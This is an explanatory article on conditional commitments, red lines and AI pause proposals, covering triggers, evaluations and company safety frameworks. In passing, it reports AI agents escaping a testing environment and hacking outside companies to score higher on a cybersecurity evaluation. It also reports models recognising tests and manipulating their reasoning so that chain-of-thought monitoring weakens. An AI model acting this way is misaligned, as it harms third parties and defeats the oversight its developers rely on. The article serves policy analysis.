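# Conditional commitments and pre-agreed red lines on AI risk

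## What a conditional commitment on AI risk is

A conditional commitment on AI risk is a promise to take a stated action if a stated signal appears. For example, an AI company might promise that if one of its models can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release that model until safeguards reliably keep users from getting that help. The company can make this promise without believing that such a model is close, or even possible.

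Holden Karnofsky helped work out the idea of conditional commitments in 2023 and explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He calls them if-then commitments, and their general form is this: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or development itself, for as long as it takes to put them there. The promise to delay is the most important part because it commits the developer in advance to putting safeguards ahead of its schedule if a model reaches X before Y is ready.

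In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person, through back-and-forth conversation, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The primer's notes describe that person as probably a college graduate, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend but no deep expertise. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. Y requires both that the model reliably withhold such advice from even a determined user and that a terrorist group be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run it. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even keep it in storage.

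### The basic terms

These promises mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Because the most advanced models keep changing, some people have looked for a proxy that is easier to measure. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that any developer whose models take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train should have a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. The figure came from a 2023 US executive order, and the Federation meant it as a stopgap.

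An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For the weapons example, the ideal evaluation would give reasonably talented novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, ask both groups to make and release a weapon, and count how many succeed. Nobody could run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Participants can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a pathogen that does not spread among humans. A human expert can play the part of a future model by advising participants over chat, which shows where in the work advice helps most. The easiest method, and the most common in 2024, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easier task is very unlikely to manage the harder one, but success on the easier task is much weaker evidence that it can.

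Evaluations can both underestimate and overestimate a model's abilities. Testers may miss an ability because they prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. A model may also pass a test by repeating answers from its training data.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model. Developers can limit harmful use by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask, or trying to remove the dangerous knowledge. Other safeguards protect the weights from theft. The weapons example needs both kinds, because someone who steals the weights can undo the refusal training. Even without the weights, users have found patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, that get a model to break its rules.

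Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing more capable AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI in September that the fully autonomous form was not yet happening. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August the company's research organization was already using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy. Recursive self-improvement could serve as the signal in a conditional commitment. It could also shorten the time between a warning sign and the danger, leaving a developer less time to prepare its safeguards.

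### Seven parts

A conditional commitment needs a trigger, a way to detect it, someone who decides whether it has occurred, a required response, a release condition, enforcement, and a rule for revision. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an earlier list of five items: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Its accountability item combines several functions that are easier to understand separately. The bioweapons promise is a useful example because it fails in a different way depending on which part the company leaves out.

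If the company drops the definite trigger and promises to act if its models become dangerous, any later dispute will be about what counts as dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists made this complaint about Anthropic's first policy, which required stricter safeguards when access to a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Safeguards are expensive, and a developer that doesn't want to pay for them can decide that the increase isn't substantial. Karnofsky's budget, deadline and 10 percent leave less room for that, though no one can measure the percentage directly.

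A precise trigger is useful only if someone checks whether it has been met. A company that tests its models only just before release may already have been storing a weapon-capable model, and letting its staff use it, for months. Testing therefore has to happen during training and give warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes in the Carnegie Endowment primer, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods). The company aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that a model that had just passed one test could not reach the real threshold before the next.

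Someone then has to judge the results. If a model answers most of a set of virology questions but botches a laboratory protocol, for example, they have to decide whether that counts as a substantial chance. If managers whose product launch depends on the answer make that decision, the public learns little from hearing that the model stayed below the threshold. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes this criticism of one of OpenAI's triggers. According to the post, outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

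The response has to be specific as well. A promise to "take appropriate measures" would let the company release the weapon-capable model with a warning label. Google DeepMind's first framework had a milder version of this problem. It listed levels of safeguards but left the company to decide case by case which level each capability required. METR gives a much more specific version of the bioweapons promise. Under it, a developer that cannot stop misuse must not deploy the model at all, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

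Once work has stopped, the company needs a condition for starting again. In the example, it waits until its safeguards work, but someone has to define what "work" means. One option is red teaming, in which specialists, perhaps from outside the company, try to extract the dangerous advice, and the safeguards pass only if the specialists fail. Without such a condition, the company can restart whenever it loses patience. The forum post on OpenAI's red line says this part is missing too, because OpenAI never defined the safeguards that would meet its own "critical" standard. For some capabilities, perhaps nobody could define them. METR thought that safeguards for an AI able to automate AI research, or to bring about human extinction, might require scientific advances that could take a long time, and that a developer might commit to pause indefinitely until then.

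A company can have all of this in place and still release the model. If no auditor checks compliance, no board or regulator can step in, and breaking the promise carries no penalty, the promise binds only a company that would have behaved well anyway. METR in 2023 and Karnofsky in 2024 both expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and wanted regulation to follow.

If a company can change its commitment just before a launch, the commitment doesn't constrain it. METR asked for a process that keeps changes from being rushed or opaque. Forbidding changes altogether would also do harm, because tests and safeguards become outdated quickly. Karnofsky warned that many of those in use in 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Some commitments may also include an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitment in circumstances such as a less careful rival being about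 to overtake it. Under METR's suggested version, the developer must first have exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. It must then make the embarrassing admission to its employees, its board and state authorities that its work is no longer safe.

### Red lines, and rules that apply at once

A red line is a capability, behavior or use that parties agree must not occur, either at all or without agreed safeguards. An agreement that no AI system may ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon would be an outright ban, which would apply however good the safeguards became. Parties could also agree not to deploy any model that can coach a novice through making a weapon until its safeguards work. That restriction would stop applying to a given model once its safeguards worked.

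That second agreement is very similar to the bioweapons promise, and people often use "red line" and "conditional commitment" interchangeably. A red line specifies what must not happen, while a conditional commitment specifies what someone will do when a signal appears. The signal may come well before the line. For example, a developer might halt training when tests show that a model is approaching the line, so that the model never reaches it. Governments can agree on a red line without deciding who will monitor it or what follows a breach.

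Ordinary regulation applies regardless of what AI becomes able to do. California's AB 1864, one of four state bills that Lehane endorsed on OpenAI's behalf in September 2026, would make companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards. It deals with the same danger as the bioweapons promise, but it would apply whether or not an AI model crossed a threshold. A pledge to reach a certain standard of security by a certain year is also unconditional. Legislatures and companies can each make either kind of rule. Even a conditional commitment requires the developer to pay for testing from the first day, before the trigger is met.

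### From company policies to shared limits

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company framework of this type, dates from 19 September 2023. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. METR, which had helped write the policy, published its general outline a week later, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December.

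Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The company would develop or deploy the model further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk that low.

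That is a strong response on paper. It has a release condition, and signatories also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government, and then assesses its own remaining risk. The text has no penalty for getting it wrong. The UK government announced that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* included a call for international agreement on red lines.

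Karnofsky's primer came out in September 2024, when three companies had relatively detailed frameworks. In September 2025, the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was asking for limits that would also bind its rivals. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers commit to common limits, which they would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.

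## Why tie action to a future signal instead of acting now or waiting

People who follow AI closely disagree about whether and how soon it could cause a catastrophe, but a conditional commitment lets them act together anyway. Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are a fantasy and someone who expects them next year can both agree that a company should hold back a model that can coach a novice through making one. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the approach "worldview-agnostic" for this reason. If the dangerous capability never appears, companies carry on as before, apart from making a plan and running regular tests.

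*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, made the same argument to scientists. It appeared in 2023, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper proposed rules that governments could pass while experts still disagreed about how fast AI would advance. The requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. Because legislation takes time, the paper also called on the major companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime, detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinize. Regulators could then use the best of these to help set standards for everyone.

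They wanted action to begin before the milestones were reached. They called on governments to immediately start building the capacity to license, restrict or halt AI development, and they asked companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows who gains from the compromise. Let p be the chance that a dangerous capability arrives. Stopping development costs C, which serves as the unit, so C = 1. If the capability arrives and nobody has stopped, the harm is H = 50. Finally, let s be the chance that people notice the trigger and honor the promise in time. The expected costs of the three plans are:

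- stopping now: C
- waiting: pH
- the conditional plan: p[sC + (1 − s)H]

The conditional plan incurs no loss if the capability never arrives. If the capability does arrive, the loss is 1 if the plan works and 50 if it fails.

Now take a doubter, who puts p at 0.01, and a worried person, who puts it at 0.3.

| Plan | Doubter (p = 0.01) | Worried person (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 1 | 1 |
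| Wait | 0.5 | 15 |
| Conditional plan, s = 0.5 | 0.26 | 7.7 |
| Conditional plan, s = 0.8 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| Conditional plan, s = 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| Conditional plan, s = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Both people prefer the conditional plan to waiting, however unreliable the trigger, because any chance of losing 1 instead of 50 is an improvement. With s = 0.8, the doubter also prefers it to stopping now, but the worried person would rather stop, as would anyone who puts p above about 9 percent. The worried person prefers the conditional plan only if s exceeds about 0.95.

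That figure is hard to reach, because s is the chance that testers detect the capability, that they detect it early enough, and that the company then keeps its word. If each of these has a 95 percent chance, s is only about 0.86. So the compromise holds only if triggers are reliable, and the more protection people want, the more reliable the triggers have to be for them.

The worried person might still accept the conditional plan as a second choice. Suppose the only alternative is to hold out for an immediate stop, and failing to get one means waiting. At s = 0.8, holding out is better only if the chance of getting the stop is above about 84 percent.

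The example leaves out false alarms. If the trigger has some chance of going off when there is no danger, the conditional plan becomes less attractive to everyone, especially doubters, who expect most alarms to be false. At s = 0.8, the doubter still prefers the plan to waiting as long as that chance is below about 40 percent. For someone who puts p at 0.001, the limit is about 4 percent.

The example also assumes that stopping now averts all the harm. Suppose instead that stopping today, without wide agreement, would leave some of the danger, while stopping later, with evidence, would leave none. If today's stop leaves more than about 15 percent of the danger, even the worried person does better with the conditional plan at s = 0.8.

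People disagree about H and C as well as about p. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake would set H higher than 50. If H is 1,000 and s is still 0.8, anyone who puts p above half a percent would rather stop now, including the doubter. A lower cost of stopping also lowers that threshold. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow its frontier research and stay ahead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. Parrack meant running research below full speed while still deploying AI, which gives up less than stopping. If the argument is right, C is smaller than many opponents of a slowdown assume, and the case for acting early is stronger.

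### The 2023 debate over a pause

Two of the people who did most to promote scaling policies in 2023 said they would have preferred a pause if the world had agreed with them. In *We're Not Ready*, published that October, Holden Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers never intended, at between 10 and 90 percent if such AI came soon. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on making AI more capable in general, on algorithmic advances that could contribute significantly to that, and on building the hardware most useful for large training runs. He thought pauses broken up by small, careful steps forward might last decades.

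Karnofsky backed scaling policies because he saw no coalition for an immediate pause. Some people thought the risks far-fetched, others thought them real but manageable and wanted to study more capable models, and a third group cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He thought all three could support a pause under stated conditions. Agreeing on the need to prepare for one was, in his view, the most valuable step, since people could revise the conditions later. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His conclusion deserves extra scrutiny for that reason, though much of his argument went against his family's financial interest.

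He also worried that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and stockpile chips. When such a pause ended, perhaps because people felt its advocates had "cried wolf", progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. This is the leaky stop in the worked example. Karnofsky still thought a US moratorium on training runs beyond the existing state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first. He thought a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next president would probably overturn.

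One commenter on *We're Not Ready* disputed its view of the politics, arguing that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that the support would last if the pause covered hardware, because a long hardware pause would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop scaling policies, took a similar view to Karnofsky's in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also from October 2023. He wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. But he thought the risk at the time was low enough that companies could defensibly continue if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to increases in it. He guessed that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk by perhaps a factor of ten.

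In the worked example, a tenfold cut corresponds to s = 0.9 and gives the worried person a cost of 1.8, which is far better than waiting but still worse than stopping. Christiano's view had the same structure. He agreed it was reasonable to object to calling a company responsible if it imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction, and he noted that a more pessimistic person might see more than a 10 percent risk of global catastrophe even if every developer had a very good policy.

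By 2026 Karnofsky had become more skeptical of an early pause. He thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one around the point when Anthropic's original policy implied a pause should happen. The earlier pause would have prevented a lot of useful alignment research and other chances to learn about the risks, while hardly reducing the danger. He also acknowledged that there was much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, so some of the early hopes behind scaling policies now looked untenable.

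The point about learning is strong, because a year of pause is worth more late than early if researchers can learn more from more capable models. But waiting looked riskier at the time than it does in hindsight. In 2023 Karnofsky himself found it hard to rule out catastrophic risks from a modest scale-up of that year's models. An early pause might also have been useful practice, if it made later ones easier to agree on.

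### The objection that nobody can see the edge

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the precipice is. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough and that you have to stop the car. He aimed the comparison at Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he added that 85 km/h would have been a fairer description of Amodei's offer.

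The comparison applies even better to conditional commitments, since a promise to brake at the edge is useless if the driver can't see the edge. In terms of the worked example, Häggström is saying that s is low, and perhaps that nobody knows its value.

Supporters of triggers accept that dangerous capabilities can be hard to detect. Bengio and colleagues wrote that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. They concluded that any decision that relies on a model being below a red line needs a large safety margin. Commitments should therefore require action well before a model reaches the red line.

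Setting a trigger well short of the danger is a good approach when people have some idea where the danger begins. The steps in making a biological weapon are known, so testers can set a trigger at the easier ones and stop well before a model can help with all of them. The approach is weaker for recursive self-improvement, because nobody has watched an AI system take over its own development or knows which measurement would come shortly before a loss of control. A developer can still choose a margin, but can't tell whether it is large.

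The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants a pause before negotiations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland reasons that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China.

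Lifland also prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over rules that block models at capability thresholds. Given the current state of risk assessment, blocking a model would involve contested judgment calls. Lifland still thinks governments should have the power to block models, since the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Lifland's plan is also conditional, but the default is reversed. Under an ordinary conditional commitment, work continues until a signal stops it, so a missed signal leaves everyone exposed. Lifland's plan stops work until failed negotiations justify resuming it. A mistake is then more likely to mean lost time, which is the better outcome if you think the harm could be irreversible. But everyone has to bear the burden of stopping from the outset, including the doubters, whose agreement was the main attraction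 of the conditional plan.

Supporters mainly argue that an immediate stop isn't an option. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, pointed out that mature risk management for AI could take decades. He thought it unrealistic to delay either development or regulation until then, though some people favor delaying one or the other. He proposed that companies adopt rough if-then commitments now and improve them as they learn, much as they do with early versions of their products.

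That is a better reply to the political proposal than to Häggström, who was also writing about what a single company should do. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors are doing. The usual objection is that rivals would carry on, so one company's stop would avert little of the harm. But if the worried person's numbers are right, and the loss from one company's stop is no more than 1, stopping is better than carrying on as long as it removes more than about 7 percent of the danger. The dispute is then over whether stopping would remove that much or would hand the lead to someone less careful.

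### The objection that triggers are speculative

Many people who oppose restrictions on AI think even a conditional commitment goes too far. They argue that nobody has seen the dangers it is meant to prevent, so the people drafting it have to guess which capability will matter. If the drafters guess wrong, the trigger will halt useful work for no benefit.

Some AI researchers share this concern even though they take the risks seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split on whether red lines were a good idea. One participant said that red lines could handicap beneficial development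 if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Another, at a frontier company, said that automating AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have been self-inflicted harm. Almost everyone favored transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. The interviewers invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons people have than of how common each view is.

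Transformer gives the standard reply that no rule takes effect until there is evidence for it. Critics who demand "evidence-based" policy should therefore support triggers and say what evidence would change their minds. Starting to legislate only after a capability appears could mean another 24 months without rules. Bengio and colleagues thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

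The reply is right about delay, but it treats evidence as more conclusive than it is. A test result shows that a model can do something, but people can still be wrong about whether that ability is dangerous. False alarms therefore do harm, and in the worked example they do enough to put off a person who thinks the danger very unlikely. If a company stops for a threat that turns out to be nothing, its managers will also be less willing to stop the next time, so s falls. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence is one way to limit both problems. An early, uncertain sign could require more testing and better security, which a company can tolerate even if the alarm is false, and only a much clearer sign would halt training.

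Opponents also suspect that triggers protect incumbents. Testing and security take up a smaller share of a large company's budget than of a newcomer's, and the leading companies wrote the first thresholds. Both people who want AI stopped and people who want it left alone make this charge. One commenter on Christiano's post said scaling policies support regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The commenter thought companies would persuade governments to adopt the companies' own risk framework, look safe, and keep scaling.

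Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about voluntary policies if he thought they made regulation harder, but he expected them to make it easier by giving lawmakers something to build on. Karnofsky expected governments to treat the companies' promises as a minimum wherever there was political support for going further. Bengio and colleagues would most closely scrutinize the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and keep small models and low-risk academic research free of undue bureaucracy. Most of the burden would then fall on incumbents rather than newcomers. Incumbents could still design tests that suit their own models, which is a good reason to have someone else design them.

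### Committing only to build the ability to slow down

Governments and companies can commit only to building the means to slow AI down and decide later whether to use them, which requires even less agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

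The idea gained support the following month. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

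A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to pause.

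By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced an early count by Andrew Trask of 546 signatories at Anthropic (roughly 10 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (roughly 3 percent) and 199 at Google and its AI lab DeepMind (roughly 2 percent).

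The signatories disagreed widely about what should come next. Mowshowitz quoted one OpenAI employee who opposed stopping AI and another who thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. The letter didn't require them to agree on a trigger, as an ordinary conditional commitment would have, which helps explain how so many people could sign it.

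In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. They suggested that domestic regulation could come first and international agreement later. They argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent, because the American models they learn from would be less capable and the methods they could steal would be less advanced.

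A year earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, had made a more ambitious version of the request. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) wanted a global halt that might last decades. There was too little political support for one, so they asked governments to preserve the option by building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world if a legitimate authority decided to. Malo Bourgon of MIRI later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca).

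Barnett and Scher describe three capacities that a halt would need. The first is emergency response, for example to an AI system that has escaped its developer and is trying to gain power. The second is a pause of months to years, which would allow time to work out something more durable. The third is a moratorium that could last much longer. All three would depend heavily on knowing where the specialized chips are and what people are using them for. An off switch could also allow halts of different lengths that cover different activities, so governments could use it against terrorism or the spread of dangerous models even if they never wanted a full halt.

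Much of the proposed off switch has yet to be designed. Barnett and Scher still ask what the smallest useful version would be and what legal powers a US president could use to halt AI development tomorrow. They cite the bans on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents but admit that neither is a close match. The technologies restricted in such cases often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely valuable right up until its development has to stop. They accept that a government could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and they hope that careful design and shared control among countries would reduce that risk.

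Building these tools costs much less than halting AI, and it helps people on several sides of the argument. A conditional commitment needs them because a trigger achieves little if nobody can carry out the response, and people who want to stop now need them for the same reason. But a government could pay for the tools and never use them. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, complained that the letter understated the danger by saying that society "may need" to buy time, and by implying that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and an acceptable compromise for that many signatures. Because of that ambiguity, someone could sign the letter without knowing what would persuade them to slow down.

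## What can serve as a trigger

A good trigger is set off early enough for a developer to respond before the danger arises. It has to be measurable, and it should be hard to game, so that a company can't build an equally dangerous model without setting it off. If several companies make the same commitment, the trigger also has to mean the same thing at each of them.

These requirements often conflict. A developer can count the computing operations in a training run before it starts, but that number is only loosely related to what the finished model can do. The model's ability to help someone build a weapon is much closer to what people worry about, but it is expensive to test and hard to determine before the model exists.

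### Capability thresholds

Companies gave little explanation of how they had chosen the first capability thresholds they published, in 2023 and 2024. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests criteria for choosing such thresholds, which it calls tripwires. A tripwire should describe an ability that models might gain fairly soon and that would pose a plausible threat if a company widely released a model with that ability without special safeguards. Karnofsky also looked for very high potential damage, meaning at least a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

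Triggers should also be reserved for risks whose safeguards are difficult to build, because a company can take a quick, cheap measure right away. A trigger is also less necessary if society is likely to adapt in time. For example, AI could be very useful for fraud, but early cases might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses became too severe.

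Karnofsky arrived at six abilities:

- advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state program with moderate resources deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, measured for instance in votes changed per dollar
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a state program with moderate resources
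- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research and development, or dramatically accelerating it

He offered the list as a sketch and said that further analysis might undermine the case for any item on it. He left out some abilities because another on the list should give early warning of them. AI that could do research in many fields might create many different risks, but he included only research on AI itself.

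"Dramatically" is open to interpretation, and Karnofsky noticed the same problem in the companies' thresholds, such as OpenAI's reference to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the first ability, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no practical test could show that. Karnofsky thinks the company should then arguably act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability. A limit eval also gives people who design cheaper tests a clear goal.

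Capability thresholds are close to the danger, so they give little warning unless the company acts when a model reaches some easier stage. They are also fairly easy to game, because a company that tests half-heartedly will find fewer abilities. Thresholds have also differed between companies. Google's early threshold for biology concerned "significantly enabling a non-expert", while part of OpenAI's concerned people with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate course, so a model could cross one and not the other.

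Anthropic has tried to quantify the acceleration of AI research by setting a threshold at the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. That is clearer than "dramatically", but it requires a measure of progress, and different measures give different results. It is also hard to tell what caused a faster year, since a company might simply have bought more chips. If the company waits for a full year of results, the warning comes late. Acceleration also reduces the time to respond, because at double speed, safeguards that take six months to build are ready only after what used to be a year of progress.

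### Training compute

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the simplest trigger to apply. A developer knows it before the training run begins. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run, and 10^26 operations is the same quantity at every company. This is why the 2023 US executive order used that figure and some laws also use compute thresholds.

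A compute trigger weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a developer could build it without setting off the trigger. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who said that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of how AI is accelerating AI research. If so, a compute trigger would miss much of what people fear about recursive self-improvement.

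A developer could also keep a training run small and have the model do more computation when people use it. Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers must run tests than for deciding when one of them must stop.

### Observed behavior and incidents

A company could instead promise to act when a model does something alarming, either in a test or in the world. This is attractive because nobody has to argue about whether the model is capable of the behavior. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face.

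Whether the same incident would have met a trigger depends on how the trigger was defined. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the agents followed a rule against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. The incident would have met a trigger that covered any unauthorized access to another company's systems, but not one that covered only the manipulation of people.

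Incidents come too late to prevent the first harm, so they are useful as triggers only if minor ones tend to come before major ones. Companies can also avoid finding them. A company that monitors its agents closely will record more incidents than one that doesn't, so a trigger based on the number of incidents would penalize it for monitoring. Outsiders can correct for this only if every company has to watch for the same things and report what it finds.

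Behavior in tests gives earlier warning, but it is becoming harder to interpret. Pachocki expects future models to be more aware of when someone is testing or training them. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test would not set off the trigger.

### Estimated risk of harm

Capabilities and incidents matter because of the harm they could lead to, so a company could make estimated harm the trigger. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to something like this when they promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and keep the risk that remains after safeguards below them. Because this kind of trigger takes safeguards into account, two companies might have equally capable models and only the one with weak security would have to stop.

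Suppose a company promises to stop if the yearly chance of its model causing a $100 billion catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000. One analyst puts the chance at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 5,000. The first estimate would require the company to stop, and the second would let it continue. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which analyst is right, so the company can choose which one to believe.

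In late 2024 Karnofsky wrote that early work on how AI catastrophes might happen had not yet produced an in-depth public report on any of his tripwires. He expected judgments about likelihood and acceptable risk to play a large role whatever researchers did. Risk estimates seem more useful for choosing capability thresholds, which is how he used them, than as triggers themselves, because analysts can then debate the estimates before a product launch depends on them.

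### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In late 2026, OpenAI tried to find a number that was almost as easy to measure as compute but more closely related to what a model can do. Its proposal developed over three texts.

The first was Pachocki's essay of 6 September. He thought that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He was especially worried about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI used this to learn how its models behaved in unfamiliar situations, but it was becoming less reliable. Models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they mixed it with messages and tool use that developers had to supervise. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had also made models much smarter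 without any written reasoning.

In his essay, Pachocki wanted company policies such as Anthropic's to become mandatory "safety bars" for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He did not suggest in the essay what to measure.

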